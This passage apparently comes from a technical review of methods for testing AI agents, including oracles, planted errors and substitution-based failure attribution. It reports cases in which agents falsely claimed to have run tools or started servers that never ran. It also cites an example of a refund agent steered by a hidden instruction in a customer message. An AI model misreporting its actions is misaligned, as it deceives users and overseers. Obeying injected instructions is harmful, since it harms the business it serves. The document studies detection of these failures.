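These solutions are good evidence that a task is possible. If an agent fails one of the 103 solvable AndroidWorld tasks, the tester knows typed commands could have completed it. The best agent tested, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, succeeded in 80.9% of its attempts at those tasks.

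The solutions are much less suitable as a step-by-step standard. They average 3.7 steps on AndroidWorld, while the best agent averaged 15.2 across the whole benchmark. Some of the extra steps were probably wasteful, but others were necessary because the best agent had to find out where an app keeps its data. The agent that wrote the solutions could learn this from earlier attempts. Comparing the two sequences step by step would penalize reasonable exploration, as CanTest's planning oracle can.

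The loop is also only partly automated, since each round needs a reviewer and each accepted solution needs three more people. Gu and colleagues checked each AndroidWorld solution against only one version of the task's data, so a tester who changes the data should rerun the solution. The solutions are not divided by capability, so to use one in a repair experiment, a tester would have to decide which commands replace the agent's retrieval, which replace its plan, and when in the run to make each replacement.

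### Actions that never took place

Verifiers cannot detect some errors from the final state. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 255 user-reported bugs in two coding agents, Codex and Gemini-CLI, and two toolkits for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. All the bugs arose between the language model and the harness, the ordinary code that runs the model's tools and manages its context. The largest group was 108 silent errors, in which the agent seemed to work normally but gave a wrong result without warning. These counts come from actively discussed reports, so they do not measure how often such errors occur in use.

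In 20 of the 255 cases, the model made a false statement about what it had done or observed. In one case, a Codex agent reported that it had started a development server, opened the browser's developer tools, cleared the network log and inspected a request. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the harness had no record of the calls. In a CrewAI case, the agent returned what looked like web search results although its search tool had never run.

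A tester can catch these errors without an expert model by checking that every action the agent claims to have taken matches a call in the harness's log. For the refund agent, the tester could catch a false "I have refunded $18" by looking at the database, but would need the log to catch a false "I have checked with the warehouse", because checking with the warehouse doesn't change the database. The tester needs a complete log and a way to extract the claims from the agent's text, probably with another language model.

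The log can also supply an expected output for memory. In another Codex case, the agent had edited several files when the harness summarized its long context. The summary left out the edits, so the agent forgot them, made a new plan and waited for the user. A program can list the edited files from the log and check that the summary mentions each one. Unlike CanTest's memory oracle, this check can be interpreted in only one way, because the log records what the agent did.

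A matching log entry proves only that a call took place. An agent that searches the web, ignores the results and invents its own will still pass a check that compares its claimed actions with the log. To detect this, the tester also has to compare the agent's answer with what the search returned.

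## Checking an oracle before relying on it

An oracle can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a correct agent output that the oracle rejects, and a missed error is a faulty output that it accepts. Barr and colleagues call an oracle incomplete if it raises false alarms and unsound if it misses errors.

As evidence for CanTest's oracles, Chen and colleagues report a repair rate, the share of failed runs that succeed after substitution. Checks that take less work can find many faults in an oracle before a tester sets up a substitution experiment.

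Even a low rate of mistakes matters, because a capability oracle gives a verdict at every step. If it is wrong at 5% of steps, and the mistakes are independent, only 36% of 20-step runs will be free of wrong verdicts. *LERa* (Pchelintsev, Patratskiy and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of wrong verdicts on a simulated household robot that revises its plan whenever a checker reports a failed action. The robot completed 50% of one set of tasks with a perfect checker, 34% when 5% of the checker's verdicts were reversed at random, and 22% when 15% were reversed. A tester's oracle does not steer the agent in this way, but its mistakes accumulate over a run just as quickly.

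### Precision and recall on 200 steps

In this invented example, people examine the camera images from 200 steps and decide at which ones the agent's perception was wrong. They find 20 errors. The perception oracle has judged the same steps:

| | People found an error | People found no error |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle reported an error | 16 | 18 |
| Oracle accepted the output | 4 | 162 |

Recall is the share of real errors that the oracle reported, here 16 of 20 (80%). Precision is the share of its reports that were right, here 16 of 34 (47%). More than half the reports were false alarms, even though the oracle flagged only 18 of the 180 correct steps (10%).

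Accuracy, the share of verdicts that were right, is 89%. It is a poor measure here because an oracle that accepted everything would score 90%.

Precision is low because errors are rare. If p is the share of steps with an error, r the recall and f the share of correct steps that raise a false alarm, then

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

With r at 80% and f at 10%, precision depends heavily on p:

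| Steps with an error | Errors caught per 1,000 steps | False alarms per 1,000 steps | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% |

The oracle's precision therefore falls as developers improve the agent, even if the oracle stays the same. When errors are rare, preventing false alarms also raises precision more than catching more errors does. In the last row, catching every error would raise precision only to 17%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 25%.

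Two hundred steps are enough for a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate but not of recall, because only 20 of them are errors. The 95% confidence interval for catching 16 of 20 runs from about 58% to 92%. A tester who labels only the steps the oracle reported saves time and can still measure precision, but can't tell how many errors the oracle missed.

### Running the expected outputs and an idle agent

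The easiest check needs no labels. The tester runs the oracle's expected outputs from start to finish, which should pass, and then runs an agent that does nothing, which should fail. If the expected outputs fail, the oracle is likely to raise false alarms, because it either requires something that does not work or rejects something that does. If the agent that does nothing passes, the oracle misses errors.

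Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, did both on 720 generated tasks before paying to run any models. Their benchmark tests whether a model can find and replace the action that made an agent fail, and compares the result with a placebo rerun. The tasks simulate back-office work at an online shop, such as paying compensation for late deliveries, recalling products and recording damaged stock. A checker compares the final records with a list of expected effects, including refunds that must be correct to the cent. A program that carried out the expected effects passed all 720 tasks, and an idle agent failed all of them.

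This is good evidence that the tasks are possible and that the checker can recognise a completed one. It does not show that the expected effects are right, because the solver and the checker both rely on them. If an expected refund amount were wrong, the solver would pay that amount and the checker would accept it.

The check is more informative when it uses an independent standard to measure whether the expected outputs worked. Pchelintsev and colleagues gave simulated robots ready-made "ground-truth" plans and judged success by the objects' final positions and states. In two simulators, VirtualHome and PyBullet, the plans always succeeded if nothing in the scene changed and no action failed. In ALFRED, a third set of household tasks, they succeeded only about 75% of the time.

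Most of the failures came from the templates behind ALFRED's plans, which don't account for objects hidden inside containers. A robot that had to fetch a knife from one of several drawers might go to an empty one. This flaw lowered the success rate by roughly 15 to 20 percentage points, and simulator bugs lowered it by about five more. A planning oracle built from these templates could mark an agent wrong for opening the right drawer.

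For CanTest, a tester could make the simulated robot follow the pathfinder's route and check that it stops close enough to the target, stays within the step limit, and obeys conditions such as avoiding the stairs. The tester can also feed each expected output back into its own formula as if the agent had produced it. The error should be 0 (for perception, after rescaling). This second check takes minutes and would expose a misreading of the double bars in the formulas.

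The memory oracle may not reach 0 even when it works as intended, because the language model that scores it is told to give some accurate descriptions less than full marks. The oracle's score still helps in choosing a threshold, since a threshold below it would produce false alarms for perfect memories.

An idle navigation agent reports no objects, remembers nothing and plans to stay where it is. If N in the perception formula counts the agent's detections, the formula divides by zero, and the verdict depends on how the programmer handled that case. The decision oracle should accept the idle agent, because it stays put as planned. The tester can check that oracle by choosing the agent's actions at random from the four available. About three quarters of the choices will differ from the plan, and the oracle should flag each mismatch.

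Testing the oracle with an idle robot would also have exposed some of the false passes that Valle, Lu and colleagues found in their study of robot quality. In those runs, the object was already at its destination at the start. But an oracle can correctly fail an idle agent and still miss subtler errors. For example, a perception oracle that ignored every door would pass both halves of the check if it handled sofas and tables correctly.

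### MANGO's verdicts against existing ones

If a benchmark already has an oracle, the tester can compare its verdicts with the new oracle's. Valle and colleagues did this for MANGO, using the end-state oracles that came with LIBERO_10 and RoboCasa. They took all 303 generated oracles that the simulator could run and evaluated each on up to ten attempts at its task. They chose successes as well as failures from early, middle and late in the task. The simulator could not restore the starting conditions for 216 runs, which left 2,814. At about 200 seconds each, these runs would take 156 hours if done one after another.

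| | Existing oracle: failure | Existing oracle: success |
|---|---|---|
| MANGO: failure | 1,667 | 166 |
| MANGO: success | 97 | 884 |

MANGO's verdicts matched the existing ones in 91% of runs. If we treat the existing verdicts as correct, MANGO's precision was 0.91 and its recall was 0.95. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.93.

Because 63% of the runs were failures, an oracle that reported a failure every time would have an accuracy of 0.63 and an F1 of 0.77. MANGO does much better, but the baseline for its F1 of 0.93 is 0.77 rather than 0.

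In other cases, the baseline scores about as well as the model. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined Aegis, a benchmark that tests whether a model can identify which agents in a group conversation were at fault. GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 50.0%, while blaming every agent each time scored 49.2%. Only a stricter measure clearly separated them. GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of cases, compared with 1.5% for blaming everyone.

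A high average can also hide an oracle that does badly on a particular task. MANGO's oracles had an overall recall of 0.95, but on one RoboCasa task, which required the robot to put an object in a container, they flagged only 10 of the 58 runs that the existing oracle had marked as failures.

### Which side was wrong

Valle and colleagues then inspected all 263 disagreements by hand. The counts below combine their explanations with their results for each task.

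| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in the generated oracle | 93 | The check for a closed door named the wrong object |
| Simulator physics | 135 | An object bounced out of its container |
| Existing oracle was wrong | 25 | A closing door pushed a misplaced bottle into the cabinet |
| No explanation given | 10 | |

Valle and colleagues report that the existing oracle was wrong in 48 cases, but their results for the three tasks concerned add up to 25, and with 48 the groups would add up to more than the total.

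Only about a third of the disagreements were clearly MANGO's mistakes. A tester who treated the existing verdicts as the truth would have counted every disagreement as MANGO's error, including those where MANGO was right. A disagreement means that either at least one oracle is wrong or the two check different things, and someone has to look at the run to find out which.

The 135 simulator cases are debatable. In 48 of them, an object met the condition for being in the container and then bounced out. Valle and colleagues attribute this to unrealistic physics and consider MANGO's pass correct, but a user who wanted the object put away might reasonably call it a failure, since the object ended up outside the container. MANGO checks only that each condition holds at some point, so it could also pass a real robot that put a cup on a shelf so badly that the cup fell off.

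Inspecting disagreements also misses mistakes that both oracles make. MANGO and the existing oracles use functions from the same simulators, so a faulty function can cause both to give the same wrong verdict. A tester should also inspect a random sample of the runs on which the verdicts agree.

At least for software, people seem able to judge consistently whether a failure is the agent's fault or comes from a defect in the task, such as an ambiguous specification or a broken environment. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, people made this judgement about failures on a software-engineering benchmark, and their agreement was very high (kappa = 0.929).

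### Finding the step that failed

An oracle can judge a whole run correctly but identify the wrong step. To check for this error, Valle and colleagues watched videos of 336 runs that both oracles had classed as failures, noted the first step that went wrong in each, and compared it with the step MANGO had reported.

At first, the two matched only half the time. The inspection led to faults in two simulator functions:

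- In LIBERO_10, the function that detects whether the robot has lifted an object measured height from the floor. In some scenes the threshold was below the tabletop, so objects lying on the table counted as lifted.
- In RoboCasa, the function that measures the distance between an object and the robot did not use the centre of the hand correctly.

After Valle and colleagues corrected these functions and repeated the evaluation without changing MANGO, the share of matching steps rose from 0.50 to 0.78. It was 1.00 on LIBERO_10 and 0.70 on RoboCasa, where objects still sometimes stuck to the robot's hand. The earlier result had mostly reflected the quality of the functions used to measure it, so a developer who tried to raise it by rewriting MANGO's prompts would have wasted the effort.

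The 0.78 may be higher than a tester would get with a new simulator, because Valle and colleagues found and corrected the faults on the same benchmarks they used for the final score. It also leaves out failures that MANGO missed, since the sample contained only runs that both oracles had marked as failed. Even so, comparing individual steps uncovered faults that a comparison of pass-or-fail verdicts could easily have missed. For example, if the oracle records an object as lifted when it is still lying on the table, the run still fails, but the oracle attributes the failure to the wrong step.

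For agents built on language models, a tester can start by checking the oracle against errors that other people have already labelled. *CatchBench* (2026) lists several such collections. TRAIL contains 148 records of runs with 841 errors marked by people, and AgentErrorBench contains 200 failed runs annotated by experts. AgentErrorBench has no successful runs, so a tester who wants to measure false alarms on them has to label some separately.

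### Planting known errors

Labelling natural errors is slow, and an agent that works well makes few of them. The tester can instead plant errors and count how many the oracle reports. The tester then knows the right answer in advance and can create as many examples of a rare error as needed.

In software testing, a mutant is a copy of a program with one small planted change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus sign. A tool makes many mutants, and a test detects one if it passes on the original program but fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the fraction of mutants detected. It measures missed errors, because each undetected mutant is a change that the tests accepted. Some changes don't affect what the program does, so even a perfect set of tests may not reach 100%.

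In *Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?*, Molinelli, Di Grazia and colleagues used mutation scores to compare assertions written by language models with those written by people. They collected 13,866 test oracles from 135 Java projects. All were added after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. The researchers removed each assertion and asked ten language models to write a replacement. The average mutation score was 43% for the language model tested and 45% for the original developers.

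The closeness of these averages is weaker evidence than the size of the collection suggests. Molinelli and colleagues calculated mutation scores for only four projects and one model, with 79 generated assertions:

| Project | No assertions | Language model | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| twilio-java | 3% | 15% | 25% |
| liqp | 7% | 38% | 42% |
| nfe | 45% | 79% | 61% |
| ladybug | 19% | 41% | 52% |
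| Average | 19% | 43% | 45% |

The developers' assertions did better in three of the four projects. Without nfe, the averages would be 31% for the language model and 40% for the developers. The tests scored 19% even with no assertions, because some mutants crash. The assertions therefore added about 24 percentage points for the language model and 26 for the developers.

The score also leaves out most of the language model's mistakes. The mutation tool requires tests that pass on the original program, so Molinelli and colleagues discarded 32 of the 79 assertions because they did not compile and another eight because they failed, which left 39. They checked the eight by hand and found that all were wrong and would have raised false alarms. In his later thesis, *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Test Oracle Generation* (2025), Molinelli calls this loss of about half the assertions a critical limitation.

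A mutation score also depends on which faults the tester plants. Hamidi and colleagues tested assertions against only the hardest faults, and the assertions caught very few of them.

### Planting errors in an agent's outputs

The same method works for a capability oracle. The tester takes an output that people have judged correct, changes one thing and runs the oracle again. Some changes should be harmless, so that the test can reveal false alarms as well as missed errors.

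The table applies this to CanTest's formulas, with a threshold of 0.25 for both perception and planning. The agent sees a sofa, a table and a green door, and its expected route is the five-point line across the living room. The errors are the ones calculated earlier for these cases.

| Change | Harmful? | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sofa" becomes "couch" | No | 0 | Correctly accepted |
| "Door" becomes "window" | Yes | 0.18 | Missed error |
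| Door removed, N counts expected objects | Yes | 0.30 | Caught |
| Door removed, N counts detections | Yes | 0 | Missed error |
| Route goes around a table | No | 0.33 | False alarm |
| Route ends 6 metres from the target | Yes | 0.33 | Caught |

By planting a few changes, a tester can find that averaging can hide a missed door and that a harmless detour can get the same error as a serious mistake. This can be done in an afternoon, without running the agent again.

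The resulting recall is a fair estimate for the real agent only if the planted errors resemble the ones it makes. The measured precision does not apply to the agent's ordinary runs, because it depends on how many errors the tester plants. If half the outputs contain a planted error, the oracle in the 200-step example has a precision of 89%, compared with 47% on ordinary runs. The tester should instead measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary correct steps and calculate precision from the formula.

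### Who&When Pro and errors that are too easy to spot

To see how an error affects the rest of a run, the tester has to plant it while the agent is working, because changing recorded outputs does not show this. *Who&When Pro* (2026) planted errors this way and produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks, involving text, images and video.

Each case began with a successful run. The researchers replayed it exactly up to a chosen step, planted an error there, and let the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which used the collection to train a system for locating errors, they kept only cases in which the planted error made the run fail. Each case has labels for the agent responsible, the decisive step and one of 18 kinds of error, which include mistakes of perception, reasoning, planning and action. A tester can therefore check whether an oracle reports the right step and capability.

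The selection rule makes the labels reliable, because the same run succeeded without the planted error, but it also excludes every error from which the agent recovered. An oracle that does well on these cases may therefore still miss smaller errors. Because they all end in failure, these cases also can't be used to measure how often the oracle raises false alarms in successful runs.

Planted errors can also contain clues that natural ones lack. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that looked at the words in one step at a time, without the task or the other steps. It could not detect, for instance, that an agent claiming to have found a book had found nothing two steps earlier. It still picked the planted error in all 311 runs of the agent system ALFAgent and in 95% of 3,276 runs of another, smolagents. GPT-4.1, which was given the whole run, scored 59% on ALFAgent. Deleting telltale phrases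 such as "repetitive loop" barely affected the classifier, which relied mainly on common words such as "already", "so" and "now".

ALFAgent's runs contained a second clue to where the error was. The researchers planted each error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt, and the records contained no written reasoning after that step. Picking the last step with written reasoning located the error in 310 of the 311 runs.

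Xu and Gao trained language models on these labels, and the models learned to depend on this clue. They scored at least 99.7% on the original cases, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had not been trained on the labels, lost at most nine points. Someone who chose an oracle by its score on the original cases would have picked one of the trained models, which might have been useless on runs without the clue.

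An error's position can also be a clue, even if nobody planted the error. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined labelled failures from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. In one small model's runs, always blaming the last step was correct 88% of the time on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks. An oracle that scores 90% on such a set may be relying only on position, not on what the agent did. Spreading planted errors evenly over the run removes this clue.

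The best evidence on whether results for planted errors carry over comes from AFTraj, a test set with 108 planted and 55 natural failures. Xu and Gao asked each method to find the first faulty step:

| Failures | Classifier that reads one step | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 65.7% | 48.1% |
| Natural | 20.0% | 54.5% |
| All | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The overall scores are identical, but the classifier would be much worse for finding errors that agents make on their own. The type of task may explain some of the difference, because all the coding failures were planted and most of the natural failures came from other tasks. Among tasks of one type, the classifier's gap between planted and natural errors shrank from 46 to 12.5 points, and the smaller gap could have been due to chance. A larger experiment on tasks of that type still found that a step's wording helped a classifier locate planted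 errors but not natural ones.

Whether the agent's wording can affect a capability oracle depends on how the oracle works. CanTest's planning formula compares coordinates, so the wording of the agent's reasoning cannot affect it. The memory oracle uses a language model to read the agent's description, and the model could respond to unusual wording instead of checking the facts. A tester who plants a false memory can reduce that risk by rewording correct memories in the same way. If the oracle also reports the reworded correct memories, it is responding to the style.

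## Replacing an output to find the error that caused a failure

An oracle that passes these checks can list the errors in a failed run but cannot show which of them caused the failure. CanTest finds the cause by correcting the errors one at a time.

### The procedure in CanTest

Chen and colleagues apply the following procedure to each failed run:

1. The oracles check the capabilities' outputs and list the errors.
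2. CanTest takes one error, made by capability C at step t, and goes back to that step. Everything before step t stays as it was.
3. It replaces the agent's output at step t with the oracle's expected output.
4. The agent continues from there, and its later actions change accordingly.
5. If the agent now completes the task, the error is failure-inducing.
6. CanTest does the same for every other error on the list. The earliest failure-inducing error gets the blame.

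In symbols, let τ be the original run, τ(C, t) the run after the replacement, and R the result of a run. The indicator for a failure-inducing error is

δ(C, t) = 1 if R(τ) = failure and R(τ(C, t)) = success, and 0 otherwise

The earliest-error rule is

(C*, t*) = arg min t, over all (C, t) with δ(C, t) = 1

where "arg min t" means the error with the smallest step number.

In this invented example, the agent fails to reach the bedroom behind the green door, and the oracles report three errors:

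| Error | Result after replacing it | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Step 4, perception: the agent reports a refrigerator as a cabinet | Still fails | 0 |
| Step 9, planning: the agent plans to go straight across the living room instead of turning left | Succeeds | 1 |
| Step 12, perception: the agent misses the green door at the edge of its view | Succeeds | 1 |

The mistake about the refrigerator did not affect the outcome. With the corrected plan at step 9, the agent turns left, sees the green door and walks through. With the corrected labels at step 12, it learns about the door later and turns back. Both errors are failure-inducing, so the failure is attributed to the earlier one, planning at step 9, although better perception would also have prevented it.

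The procedure takes one rerun per error. A tester who wants only the earliest failure-inducing error can test the errors in order and stop at the first rerun that succeeds, which takes two reruns here instead of three.

The expected output must also be in a form that the agent can use. A list of object names is easy to insert into a text memory but not into MGDM's numerical encodings, and Chen and colleagues do not explain how they inserted it.

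### Where the earliest-error rule breaks down

Chen and colleagues define attribution as if exactly one capability were responsible for each failure, but their rule can select more than one. If the agent misses the green door at step 12, its perception and its plan may both differ from the expected outputs at that step, and correcting either one may prevent the failure. Both errors then tie for the smallest step number. Chen and colleagues give no rule for ties, but a tester could break this one by blaming the capability that runs first, which is perception.

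The rule also depends on how much room for error the task leaves. Suppose the agent may take 40 steps and would need 25 without any errors. It makes two errors, and each wastes the same number of steps:

| Steps wasted by each error | Neither corrected | One corrected | Both corrected | Failure-inducing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 steps, fails | 35 steps, succeeds | 25 steps, succeeds | Both |
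| 20 | 65 steps, fails | 45 steps, fails | 25 steps, succeeds | Neither |

When each of the two errors wastes 10 steps, correcting either one prevents the failure, and CanTest attributes the failure to the earlier error alone, although both contributed equally. When each wastes 20 steps, the errors are more serious, but CanTest finds no failure-inducing error because it corrects only one at a time, which no longer prevents the failure.

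*Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) handles both situations by looking for every set of replacements that makes the run succeed and contains no smaller set that would also do so. If correcting either of two errors, u or v, is enough, the answer is {u} and {v}. If the agent needs both corrections, the answer is {u, v}.

The method tests single replacements first, then pairs. The evaluation used simulated workflows in which four agents exchange numbers, with planted errors and known correct messages. In 90 cases, the method found every set of replacements needed to fix the failure. It used 25 reruns on average, compared with 56 for trying all single replacements and pairs. Testing only single replacements missed every pair in which both replacements were needed.

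The method saves reruns partly by skipping pairs in which one event leads to the other. It therefore returned no answer in any of 30 additional cases where the second error came after the first in a chain. Errors in a navigation run are usually linked in this way, because each action changes what the agent sees next. A tester would have to try the skipped pairs too, and a run with 20 errors has 190 pairs.

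In a chain, correcting the first error may put the agent on a different path where the second never occurs. It makes more sense to correct the first error, apply the oracles to the new run, and then correct an error they reveal there.

A late correction can also make a run succeed despite an earlier, undetected mistake. Suppose the agent misses the green door and RAM misses it too, so the perception oracle reports no error. The agent leaves the living room. At step 20, the planning oracle reports an error, and CanTest replaces the plan with a route computed from the full map. The route leads back through the green door and the agent reaches the bedroom, so CanTest identifies planning as the cause of the failure, even though the planning module may have made the best plan possible without knowing about the door.

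This can happen even when the perception oracle works. CanTest's formula replaces one output at one step, but a perception module that misses the door once may miss it again at the next step. ApexNav might also discard the corrected label if later views do not confirm it. The perception error would then appear harmless, and the tester could blame a later planning error instead. A tester can check for this by correcting perception for several steps in a row.

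In some failed runs, no single replacement would make the run succeed. The agent may need several corrections, the oracle's output may be wrong, or the agent may be unable to use a correct output. In these cases, the rule identifies no error as the cause.

Chen and colleagues do not report any runs that failed whichever output was replaced. The failures they attribute to the four capabilities add up to the totals they use to calculate CanTest's advantage over other test generators. Either every failed run was saved by at least one replacement, or they left out the runs that were not. This matters to developers because any omitted runs could include the most serious failures. Anyone who uses the method should report how many failures it could not attribute.

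### Blaming a module only if no other module erred

*MoDitector*, the method for testing self-driving systems, uses a stricter rule that counts a collision against a module only if that module erred and no other did. The definition covers the whole run, but the software checks only the last half second before the collision. A module has erred if its deviation exceeds its threshold at least once in that time.

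This rule needs only a single recording of the collision, with no reruns. The developers used substitution only afterwards, to check whether the rule had identified the right module. The rule also avoids dividing blame between two errors, since it excludes every collision in which two modules erred.

It works only because the oracles allow for mistakes made earlier in the chain. If perception places a car a metre too far to the left, the prediction oracle also shifts the car's expected path a metre to the left. The planning oracle checks whether the planned path hits any object at its predicted position, rather than its real one. A perception error therefore need not also count as an error in prediction and planning. With CanTest's external references, one missed door can count as an error in three capabilities, and the strict rule would discard the run.

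Even with these allowances, many collisions do not qualify. In a preliminary study, Wang and colleagues ran two existing search methods for six hours each on Pylot, an open-source driving system, in a simulator. They then counted the collisions in which only one module had erred:

| Search method | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Control | Did not meet the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVFuzzer | 9 | 17 | 23 | 2 | 47 |
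| BehAVExplor | 6 | 57 | 9 | 3 | 190 |

The rule explained 51 of AVFuzzer's 98 collisions (52%) and 75 of BehAVExplor's 265 (28%), leaving 237 unexplained. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that correcting one module might have prevented some of those 237.

The noise experiment behind MoDitector's thresholds also shows why a list of errors is a poor guide to causes. For perception, the researchers enlarged, shrank or moved the boxes around objects. For prediction and planning, they moved points on the paths. They repeated each test three times, and the table gives the average share of runs that failed:

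| Module | Small noise | Medium noise | Large noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 3% (up to 10%) | 4% (up to 20%) | 19% (up to 50%) |
| Prediction | 1% (up to 0.1 m) | 17% (up to 0.5 m) | 45% (up to 1 m) |
| Planning | 3% (up to 0.1 m) | 15% (up to 0.2 m) | 31% (up to 0.5 m) |

The published average for medium perception noise is 6%, but the three repetitions gave 3%, 1% and 9%, which average 4%. For large perception noise, the repetitions ranged from 9% to 29%. Even so, more than half of the runs succeeded at every noise level, so a developer who treated every deviation as a cause of failure would be wrong most of the time.

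The half-second window can also identify the wrong module as the cause. Suppose the prediction module wrongly predicts that a neighbouring car will stay in its lane, and corrects the prediction only when a crash is unavoidable. If the control module then brakes slightly late, it is the only module that errs in the last half second, so the crash is attributed to it.

The strict rule suits a tester who wants clear examples for each module and can discard the rest. It is less useful to a developer who has to explain one particular crash, because that crash may well not meet the rule. Substitution gives an answer in more cases, but the answer depends more on how the tester chooses between several errors.

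### Proposed corrections instead of stored ones

Substitution is also possible without an expert model. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, have a language model propose three small corrections for each step of a failed run. The model sees the step, the steps before it and a description of the failure. A step counts as responsible if at least one of its corrections makes the run succeed:

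CRS(s) = 1 if any of the three corrected runs succeeds, and 0 otherwise

CRS stands for "Causal Responsibility Score", and s is the step. If several corrections succeed, CausalFlow keeps the one that changes the fewest words. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (43%) in mathematics, programming and two kinds of web research.

A large rewrite can repair a run without showing what was wrong. On the programming tasks, a simpler method that let the model revise its whole answer repaired 80% of failures, compared with 41% for CausalFlow, but it changed much more of the text. A developer who only needs a working program would prefer the simpler method, but a small change is more useful for finding the faulty step.

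The evidence for web research is weaker than for programming. CausalFlow could run the corrected programs, but for web research a language model predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded. After checking 30 repairs by hand for each of the two web-research benchmarks, Bonagiri and colleagues lowered the repair rate from 22% to 20% on one and from 45% to 38% on the other.

The model that proposed the corrections was also given the correct answer to the task and told not to use it directly. Without the answer, the repair rate on the harder web benchmark, SealQA Hard, fell by 21 percentage points. The rate in the main experiment was 22%, so if both tests used the same failures, hardly any repairs remained. On the programming tasks, the repair rate rose slightly without the answer. CausalFlow therefore seems most trustworthy where a program can check the result.

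All three proposals may be bad, so a step with a score of 0 may still have caused the failure. CanTest has a similar weakness when its single expected output is wrong, but that output is stored, so a tester can check it beforehand.

### Asking the agent to decide again

In *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), the software returns the agent to a step, has it decide again instead of supplying a corrected output, and lets it continue. The software repeats this many times and measures how often the run still fails. If the agent nearly always avoids the failure after deciding again at a certain step, the original decision there mattered.

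Shah's example is a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call moves the money, but it only carries out the decision made one step earlier. The agent will almost certainly pay again if it repeats just the tool call, but it may refuse if it repeats the decision.

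When the agent decides again at an early step, it also decides again at every later step. Repeating the harmless order lookup might prevent the refund, because the agent then makes the refund decision again too. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which deciding again has a clear effect, whereas CanTest blames the earliest step at which a correction works.

If deciding again had a clear effect at both step 9 and step 12 of the navigation example, Shah's rule would select step 12. The earliest such step is the first chance to prevent the failure and the latest is the last chance, but neither is necessarily the step most worth fixing.

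Shah also has a way to share the blame between steps. Consider a run that fails only if two decisions both go wrong, where each goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent decides again. Both went wrong in the original run. The chance of failure depends on which of the original decisions the tester keeps:

| Original decisions kept | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Only the first | 0.30 |
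| Only the second | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors, averages how much each decision adds to the chance of failure over every order in which the tester could put the decisions back. The first decision adds 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 if it is put back first and 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70 if it is put back second, an average of 0.455. The second decision also averages 0.455, so together they account for the full increase of 0.91, from 0.09 to 1.00.

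From repeated runs, Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps that jointly caused the failure, and close to zero for a third step that did not matter. This describes a joint failure better than blaming a single step. But estimating each probability takes many runs, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of steps. Shah tested the method only on artificial cases with a known answer.

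Having the agent repeat a step also cannot identify a mistake that it makes every time. If the perception module always misses the green door from a certain spot, repeating the step changes nothing and the error appears harmless, whereas an oracle's output would correct it. But an agent may succeed on a second attempt without any correction. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), rerunning failed tasks from the beginning without guidance rescued 14 of them for one system of agents, AG2, while replacing a suspicious step rescued 28.

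### Reasoning about a replacement without running it

Some methods, like CanTest, look for the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure, but they never rerun the agent. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a language model traces how mistakes spread through the written record of the run and selects up to four candidate steps. It then judges, from the record alone, whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure.

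This takes much less work than restoring a simulator and works for runs that nobody can repeat, but it is much less certain. On Who&When, a collection of failed runs with steps labelled by experts, the method identified the labelled step in 33% of runs from handmade systems and 50% of runs from automatically generated systems. Both figures were higher than those of the ten methods Liao and colleagues compared it with.

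The labels are judgements about what a correction would have done. Canale and Soulis point out that the benchmark would count a different step as wrong even though it may be an equally good place for a repair. They also report that always naming the last step, which scores well on existing test sets, is hardly better than chance on failures where a rerun can confirm the decisive step. A method can therefore agree with the labels without finding corrections that work. Written reasoning is useful for choosing which replacements to try first, but they still have to be tested.

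### The result depends on the agent that continues

A corrected step saves a run only if the agent can complete the rest. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) measured how much the choice of agent matters. They took failed runs by a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, and tried several replacement actions at different steps. They measured how much each replacement raised the chance of success compared with keeping the original action, both when Qwen2.5-7B finished the run and when other models did.

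In one run in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, the best replacement was to go to the fridge. The best point to make it was step 0 for the original model but step 20 for the larger Qwen2.5-14B, because the larger model could already succeed from step 0 without the replacement. Across 30 ALFWorld runs, the best step for a replacement was the same for both models only 32% of the time. Results from two separate sets of reruns with the original model matched 62% of the time, so chance explains only part of the difference between the models.

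CanTest lets the tested agent continue, which is the right choice because a tester who uses a faster or more capable agent for the reruns might blame a different step. The blamed step may also change when developers update the agent. After Liao and Liang trained the small model for one round on successful repairs, it no longer needed a correction in between 73% and 82% of the places where it had needed one.

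Their results also suggest that the earliest step may not be the best one to repair. In 29 of the 30 runs, the best replacement was the next action suggested by a planner with full knowledge of the simulated house, much like CanTest's expected output for planning. But always using the planner's action at the earliest of three tested steps gave a success rate 14 percentage points lower than choosing the step by rerunning the agent.

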